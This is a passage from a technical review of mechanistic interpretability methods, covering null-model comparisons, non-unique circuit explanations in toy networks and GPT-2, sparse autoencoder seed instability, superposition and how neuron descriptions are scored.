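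The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the direction in which the state changes from one input to the other and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If all pairs of inputs share these directions, then approximately:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when the two directions coincide, 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. In the plane of h₁ and h₂, the two directions are at right angles, so the whole state has no effect, but a direction halfway between them does.

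DAS usually trains its direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, so a larger effect always scores better. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with an objective that trains the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input. They tested both on the last state before the output in fourteen models, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. The usual objective overshot this effect by a wide margin on almost all tasks, while the alternative came close to it. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for instance, the usual direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did.

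In earlier layers, training with the usual objective also overshot the whole state's effect at most locations, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Training to match the whole state's effect at the same location removed most of the excess. This is good evidence that the training objective, rather than a better choice of location, produced most of the high scores. It might also explain some of the cases in which Sutter and colleagues' linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

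According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a 2026 study by Grant and colleagues shows that interventions can push a network's internal states outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. Checking each unit separately might miss this. For example, after the diagonal patch in the toy network, h₁ = 3 and h₃ = 1. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the two never occur together in a normal run, where h₁ and h₃ are always equal.

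Copying whole activations from real inputs can still create such mixtures, because the rest of the model keeps its values from the other input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at two words of a review in Pythia-410m, the output changed about 120% as much as it did when they replaced the whole review. They therefore compare the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole state at the same location, instead of assuming that 100% is the maximum. This comparison shows how much of the direction's effect depends on leaving out the rest of the state, though a whole state with no effect might still contain useful signals that cancel each other out.

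Evidence about how the model uses a direction can help here. Makelov and colleagues compared their successful direction in the running state with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.78, compared with roughly 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to the successful direction. So besides affecting the answer, the direction had a plausible source in the S-inhibition heads and was plausibly used by the name movers.

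### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some methods produce convincing explanations whether or not the network has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) examined methods meant to highlight the pixels most responsible for an image classifier's decision. According to Makelov and colleagues, it found that a popular class of these methods was insensitive to whether the classifier had been trained. A saliency map that outlines a bird could therefore reflect the shapes in the photograph and reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

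Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a related check for probes. In their control tasks, each word gets an arbitrary label, so "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which number. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also gets 90% on the arbitrary labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

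*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 locations with a 5% risk of a false positive at each should produce about 50 positive results even if there is nothing to find.

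The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. Patterns in its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction would remove these weak correlations. The harder cases, according to the paper, are results that are far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

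Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such cases with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some with their normal weights and others with random ones. For each autoencoder, a language model described what activated each of 100 sampled features. To score a description, the language model read passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the feature responded to those words. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

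In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers. Scores were near 0.5 in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the scoring procedure did not give everything a high score. Measures of the autoencoders' reconstruction quality were also often similar for trained and random models.

However, the features differed in a way these scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features of random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe accurately, so it can get a high score without any learned computation.

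The result also varies with the setting. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. In networks trained on chess games, autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because meaningful concepts tend to appear rarely, which is the kind of pattern sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Their result is a reason not to rely on average description scores, but it does not show that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

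### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the activations. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions, another froze the encoder's weights, and a third let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. If the usual scores depend on learning the right features, these restrictions should lower the scores considerably.

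| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random, because each one still trains the parts that aren't frozen. The third also allows more learning than "slightly" suggests. Its directions can turn up to about 37° from their starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). In the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a 37° turn is enough to align a direction much more closely with a real feature than chance would. The comparison shows that high scores don't require freely learned directions,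 but not that random features are as good as trained ones.

An experiment with artificial data gives more direct evidence that the scores can be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and tested four autoencoder designs. When all the features were equally common, three designs reconstructed about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, found 99.9%, so the task was possible.

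They then made some features much more common than others, as in real language. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Most of the recovered features were among the most common. The reconstruction score alone would have given a researcher no reason to suspect that most of the features were missing.

### What makes a fair null model?

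One can object that a random transformer is not really a dead salmon, because it contains genuine information about its input. Suppose a few features combine to form an activation, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where each f is a direction and each a is how strongly that feature is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

The directions have changed, but the same features are active in the same amounts. An autoencoder that finds them has found real structure, even though training did not create it. The nonlinear steps in a transformer complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks can preserve such structure. They also found that random networks can make unstructured noise look sparser, so a random network may create some of the structure itself. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

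It follows that a random network is a fair null model for the claim that training produced a feature, but not for the claim that the feature is present in the activations. The comparison has to remove whatever the explanation credits and keep the other things that could produce the same score:

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Training produced these features | The same architecture with random weights of similar size |
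| The layers add something to the word vectors | The trained word vectors, with random weights elsewhere |
| One layer is responsible for the result | The trained model with only that layer randomised |
| A probe detects a property of the text | The same probe trained on arbitrary labels |
| A direction affects the output because it carries a particular variable | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled values of that variable |

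The scale of the random weights matters because it affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues found that trained Pythia models resembled models with random weights of matching scale more closely than they resembled Pythia before training. A badly scaled random model could make a method look better at distinguishing trained models from random ones than it is.

Randomising the whole network is also unsuitable for many claims about circuits, because a network with random weights can't do the task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives that disturb less of the model, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained version. It also points out that the comparison can take little compute. With 20 random versions, a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual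 threshold of 0.05.

A comparison that is random in the wrong way may be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether models explain their answers using the information that produced those answers. The prompts included a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that recorded which option the expert had chosen, and tested whether intervening on it changed the model's explanation, as measured by next-token probabilities.

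In the strongest case, the direction predicted the named option very well and had a larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry, which most researchers would probably have counted as a success. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had named and fitted a new direction to them, that direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Fitting a direction to these activations was enough to make it influential, even with meaningless labels.

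The size of the intervention needs checking too, because copying along two directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts. In a fourth model, the real direction beat its control on one measure, but the two interventions were not similar in size. Eftekharizadeh reported both the positive result and the imbalance. Where a direction failed to beat its control, Eftekharizadeh concluded only that the experiment had not shown that the model used the information, since the model might have used it through another route.

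*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a fair null model "a low bar". Passing this test shows that a result depends on something the null model lacks, but two incompatible explanations of the same trained network can both pass.

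## Can several different explanations be equally valid?

Statisticians have long dealt with rival explanations that fit the same evidence. They call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one setting of its parameters. The model y = abx is not identifiable, because a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give y = 6x. More measurements of x and y can't help, since the two settings agree for every x. The statistician needs other information, such as a separate measurement of a.

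Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria pick out a single mechanistic explanation. If they don't, a researcher could test her explanation on any number of prompts and still have no reason to prefer it to a rival.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons on logic functions such as XOR, keeping the networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They did this for two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

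- **Where-then-what.** The researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then interprets it by working out what the activations of its neurons stand for. Wang and colleagues worked in this order on the indirect object task.
- **What-then-where.** She starts with an algorithm, then searches the activations for a place where the network could be carrying it out, and checks the match with interventions. Distributed alignment search works this way.

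Both strategies gave more than one valid explanation. In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Méloux and colleagues found 159 valid mappings onto the network's activations when they started from algorithms. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and the same algorithm could fit in several places.

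Some of these rivals may disagree about very little. Suppose a neuron is active whenever at least one input is true. A researcher who reads high activity as "true" will say that the neuron computes OR. If she reads it as "false", she will say that it computes NOR, and she can adjust her account of the next neuron to match. The two accounts differ only in their labels. Other rivals make incompatible claims about the steps. Here are two ways to calculate XOR:

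(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

When both inputs are true, both brackets are true in the first formula and false in the second. Whether any surviving explanations differ in this way matters more than how many there are.

Méloux and colleagues still did not get unique explanations when they moved beyond a tiny network with a single easy task. They tried larger networks, a network trained on images of handwritten digits, and training a network on several logic functions at once, which could force it to use its neurons more economically and leave less room for alternatives. Using a larger network is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, because the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of connections.

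### Which tests separate the candidates?

Further tests might still pick a winner. Researchers have tried this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of its circuits give the right answer for all four possible inputs. Preferring the smallest one doesn't settle the matter, since some circuits have the same number of connections but in different places. The researchers put the two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44 in their list, through a series of tests:

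| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a little noise to the inputs | No meaningful difference |
| Use inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10) | No meaningful difference |
| Put ordinary values into the circuit's neurons | Circuit 34 follows the full network slightly better |
| Put extreme values into the circuit's neurons | Most circuits pass |
| Put ordinary values into neurons outside the circuit | Both pass |
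| Put extreme values into neurons outside the circuit | Both fail |
| Restore the circuit in a corrupted run, or corrupt it in a clean run | Several circuits score perfectly |
| Restore everything outside the circuit in a corrupted run, or corrupt it in a clean run | Circuit 34 alone scores highest |

Setting neurons inside the circuit to extreme values was uninformative, probably because these neurons have a maximum and a minimum output. Different circuits behave alike once an intervention pushes their neurons to either limit. The last test worked better because it detects what a circuit has left out. If restoring the rest of the network brings back the right answer, something outside the circuit can produce the behaviour without the circuit.

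Even this test could only help choose the neurons, not the connections between them. Several versions of circuit 34 have the same neurons but different connections, and they all scored the same. The ranking also depended on how the researchers had trained the network. They had added noise to the training inputs. When they trained a network without it, circuit 44 performed best on noisy inputs, while circuit 47 did better on inputs outside the normal range. These results come from toy networks, and other tests may be the useful ones elsewhere. But researchers could not have used most of the tests here to choose between the candidates, so passing many tests can be weaker evidence than it looks.

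### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task. Their automated search looked for circuits that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the indirect object task, the two resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both preferred the right name every time. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

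Chen, Jin and colleagues found that other search methods also gave unstable results. One returned different circuits when they changed the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. Another returned different circuits when they changed the names in the sentences but not the task.

They conclude that a task has no single privileged mechanism and that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, but their own results are less clear on the second point. Across twenty penalised searches for indirect object circuits, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and 11 appeared in all of them. That overlap is small, but each circuit contained only about 3% of the model's connections, and twenty random selections of that size would almost never share even one. The 11 shared connections alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time.

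Chen, Jin and colleagues then reduced the core to three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7% of the time. When they barred the search from using these three connections, it found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. But when they split the task by the order of the names and searched on each half separately, it found good circuits without them, so the core depended on treating both orders as one task. The full model showed the same kind of redundancy as with the backup heads: removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

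The three-connection circuit also shows why high accuracy is a weak criterion. Its only attention head is one that Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The circuit keeps the connection that supplies the information the head passes on, but none of those that control where it attends, so the head probably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, leaving the other name ahead. This method can find the indirect object, but GPT-2 does not normally use the head this way. At least some of the rival circuits may exist only because the search set the rest of the model to zero.

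A stricter criterion reduced the disagreement. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran another search method with two criteria. The first required circuits only to choose the right name, and the second required them to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The two least similar circuits for the indirect object task overlapped by 6% under the first criterion and 34% under the second. The researchers attribute the increase to connections that have little to do with the task, which the search keeps in order to match every probability. That may be right, but a circuit that has to reproduce more of what the model does also has fewer ways to succeed using a different mechanism from the model's.

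The number of rival explanations can also depend on how close the model is to changing its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a question about the first step alone (who is the main character?). This often made the models prefer Simba, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

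Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Copying the full set changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data, and the study is small, so the exact split means little. The pattern still makes sense, because if a model is nearly undecided, many small interventions will change its answer, and all of them will pass a test that checks only whether the answer changed.

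### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with features. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and the seed shouldn't matter much if an autoencoder finds the features the model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

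Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Features without a match had lower description scores on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

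In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, higher than in the earlier study, but the autoencoders were smaller, which tends to increase agreement, and the matching rule compared only the decoders. About half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

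The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activations each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time. A feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. Similarly, the data in y = abx determine the product of a and b, which is 6, but can't determine either value separately.

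Agreement between seeds also distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, which description scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stable features disappeared.

But agreement doesn't show that the features are right. It varies with the design of the autoencoder, as these results for GPT-2 show:

| Design | Active features per token | Variation reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
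|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, with a fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the most consistent features also reconstructs activations least accurately. A method can reach the same answer every time because its restrictions favour that answer.

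Matching by direction may also overstate the agreement, because two features can point in similar directions without being interchangeable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing each of two matched features has the same effect on the output, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

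### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could add stricter criteria so that fewer explanations qualify. The evidence partly supports this. Restoring everything outside the circuit separated the leading candidates in the toy network, and requiring GPT-2's circuits to match more of the output made them more alike. But the toy network's connections remained undetermined, and a researcher can always get a unique answer by adding an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the smallest circuit, which tends to discard backups. A new criterion needs a justification beyond producing a single explanation, and the researcher has to state the criterion as an assumption.

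Another response is to accept all the explanations and report what they have in common. This works well for the unstable features, where the shared region is a real finding, unlike the individual directions. To find what circuits have in common, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search on random resamples of the data (bootstrap resampling) and reporting how much the circuits vary.

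However, the components that a task's circuits share may have little to do with that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. With one search method, any two tasks' circuits in the Gemma-2 models shared at least 62% of their components, and the circuits for indirect object identification and Boolean logic were identical. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped much less, by at most 19% except between two closely related tasks. A core that appears in every circuit for a task therefore needs to be compared with other tasks' circuits made of the same kind of component.

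The components that working circuits share can be too few to explain the behaviour. If a behaviour needs P and either Q or R, the circuits {P, Q} and {P, R} both produce it, but they share only P, which isn't enough on its own. The researcher should report the alternatives as well as the overlap, since "P, with either Q or R" is a single explanation that covers both circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting an explanation that isn't unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. For prediction, this is safe only on inputs like those the researcher has tested. In the toy network trained without noise, the leading circuits agreed on the four standard inputs but behaved very differently on others. Someone who wants to know what the model will do in a new situation still has to choose between explanations that give different predictions.

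Control is a less demanding goal, because anyone who only wants a model to say "Simba" can use any group of neurons that has this effect, even if another group would work as well. The neurons may not even need to carry relevant information. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, so there was no evidence that they carried information about which capital was right.

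Preventing a behaviour is harder because disabling one circuit may leave another that can still produce it, as with backup heads. The researcher needs to find all of these circuits, but she doesn't need to decide which one is "the" mechanism.

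## When is the description of a neuron or feature correct?

A researcher who has found the neurons behind a behaviour still has to work out what each one represents. She usually writes a short description, such as "mentions of Colorado". This description is itself an explanation, and it can be wrong even if the neuron belongs in the circuit.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and it is hard to think of a short description that covers all four.

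For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Three concepts are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network gives them directions 120° apart in the plane of the two neurons:

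cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

piano = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of that concept's direction and adding the results. If only the cat is present, the readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so a layer that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. With a cat and a car, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and −1 for the third concept. The layer still detects both, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), the same values as for an empty picture.

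The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Larger layers have less interference because they have room for many directions that are almost perpendicular. Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. Cats and pianos share a neuron because they seldom appear in the same picture, not because they are related in meaning. If real networks work like this, listing the things that activate a neuron won't lead to a good description of it.

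Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives three others. A network might have few enough features to give each its own perpendicular direction, but those directions might not line up with the neurons, as in the addition network whose two neurons held S + 2c and 2S − c. A network might also represent features non-linearly, or build its representations without anything that deserves to be called a feature.

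### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is common, it makes sense to look for the directions and ignore the neurons. For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder's encoder gives each feature a strength aᵢ, and its decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts to get a reconstruction x̂:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the e, b, c and d values to make the following quantity small over many activations:

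‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any input. λ sets the balance between the two. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions for cat, car and piano, and use only the cat feature for a picture of a cat.

This training objective doesn't measure what a feature means or how later layers use the activation, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the model's own features. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" as perpendicular vectors of length 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each reconstructs a red square with a total strength of 2. An autoencoder with a single "red square" feature along the diagonal produces the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The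 penalty is therefore lower for the combined feature, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

### What is a feature?

One might hope to settle whether "red square" is a real feature by looking up the definition. Researchers use several:

| What "feature" means | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A property of the input that people recognise | The network may use properties for which people have no word |
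| A direction in the activations | There are infinitely many directions, so something else has to pick out the real ones |
| A property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron | The answer may change each time the network grows |
| A unit that a sparse autoencoder learns | The units depend on the autoencoder's size, design and random seed |
| Something that predicts a concept and also affects the model's behaviour | The researcher has to choose the concept before she can test it |

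In practice, it is hard to say when a network is "large enough". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. One neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller networks and had split into neurons for specific cars in the larger ones. No size stands out as the one at which the "real" car features appear.

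Researchers haven't agreed on a definition partly because they want different things from it. Someone who builds a detector for a known concept needs a feature to match that concept. Someone who reverse engineers an algorithm needs the units that the algorithm operates on, whether or not people have names for them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They describe a neuron mainly by which earlier neurons drive it and how its output affects later neurons, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

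The definition of a feature determines what its description has to get right. If a feature is a property of the input, the description only has to identify the right inputs, but if it is part of a mechanism, the description also has to fit the feature's effects.

### How researchers score descriptions

In 2023, OpenAI researchers including Cammarata automated the writing and scoring of descriptions. They showed GPT-4 some passages along with a neuron's activation on each token and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. They then scored the description with a method called simulation, in which a language model given only the description predicts the neuron's activation on every token of a passage. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations and 0 means the two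 are unrelated.

A simpler test is detection, in which a judge reads whole passages and uses the description to pick out those that activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and describe them. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

That is a good result, but random text makes the test fairly easy. A judge who thinks a Colorado neuron responds to "American places" will also do well, because few random passages mention American places. Passages about Utah would expose the mistake. If a neuron is rarely active, an accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. The judge correctly flags 95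 passages and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron.

Neither test measures the neuron's effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues therefore also ablated neurons and measured how much the model's loss rose. They then filled in activations predicted from the description and measured how much of the increase this reversed. In the range where neurons are strongly active, the predictions reversed 73% of the increase that could be reversed. This test is more demanding than detection because the predictions have to be about right on individual tokens, and errors matter more where the model depends on the neuron.

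New text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This makes it hard to dismiss the descriptions as coincidental summaries of a few examples, but it does not rule out that an unrelated kind of text also activates the same neuron.

A neuron's inputs can suggest a different description from its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. For both prompts, the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. A researcher who looked only at the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although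 it promotes the same token in both cases.

### Strong activations and the rest

Researchers have usually described a neuron by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This saves time, but the description may fit those passages and little else.

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT often had an obvious theme, but that the theme changed when the sentences came from a different collection of texts. Shone and Dunlap list this among the findings that led researchers to move away from neurons. It could happen if, for example, a neuron responds to both chess and cooking. A researcher who searches only a chess magazine would conclude that the neuron responds to chess, and one who searches only a recipe book would conclude that it responds to cooking. Each description would also work on new pages of the same publication, so held-out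 text is a weak check unless it comes from a different source.

Simulation scores can hide the problem too, because a few large values dominate a correlation. Here is a made-up neuron on eight tokens, with predictions from the description "Titanic":

| | Titanic | the | of | and | steam | voyage | engine | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
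| Predicted activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95, even though the description misses four of the five tokens that activate the neuron. This matters only if the weak activations affect later layers. If they do, "Titanic" leaves out most of the cases where the neuron contributes; otherwise, it is a good description of the neuron's role.

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter standard to the OpenAI descriptions. They read a description as the claim that a neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. This standard separates two errors that a correlation combines. A description can be too broad, covering texts that don't activate the neuron, or too narrow, missing texts that do. They also tested whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled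 the concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

"All and only" is a strict standard for a short English description. A description with exceptions can still be informative, just as "opens at nine" tells you something about a shop that closes on public holidays. But the result shows that a description can get a high simulation score and still make many errors.

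Another approach is to look at the whole range of activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure how much a neuron's activations on one concept overlap with its activations on others. This gives a graded answer and doesn't require a threshold for when an activation counts. They use the measure to compare autoencoder features with the original neurons, which they say nobody had done quantitatively in this way.

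### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neurons had been much easier to describe than researchers thought. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had helped establish the opposite view by co-writing the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and by starting the 2023 project at OpenAI.

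He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the grid of images, asked what single thing they might have in common, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that it responds to V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction.

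These extra examples matter because almost any two things have something in common. "V shape" would be a weak explanation if it covered only cats and cars. But "V shape" makes predictions that "cats and cars" doesn't, such as that the neuron will respond to a flame and not to an animal with a rounder outline, and those predictions seem to be right. A better test would be to change only the sharpness of the outline in a picture of a cat.

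Cammarata also disputes the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector that fed into a set of dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later use. If so, some later neuron should read the combination, as the later layer did in the example with cats, cars and pianos. Cammarata now says nothing reads it. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

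Cammarata's other main evidence comes from retraining. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but after making architectural changes that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, he rated 99–100% of them "easily interpretable". If the neurons had been hard to interpret because the network had too few of them, these changes should not have helped so much. However, the rating is his own judgement, and an image classifier has far fewer concepts to represent than a language model.

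For most of the remaining cases, he proposes what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional things during training, each related to the one before. One language model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead group things in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

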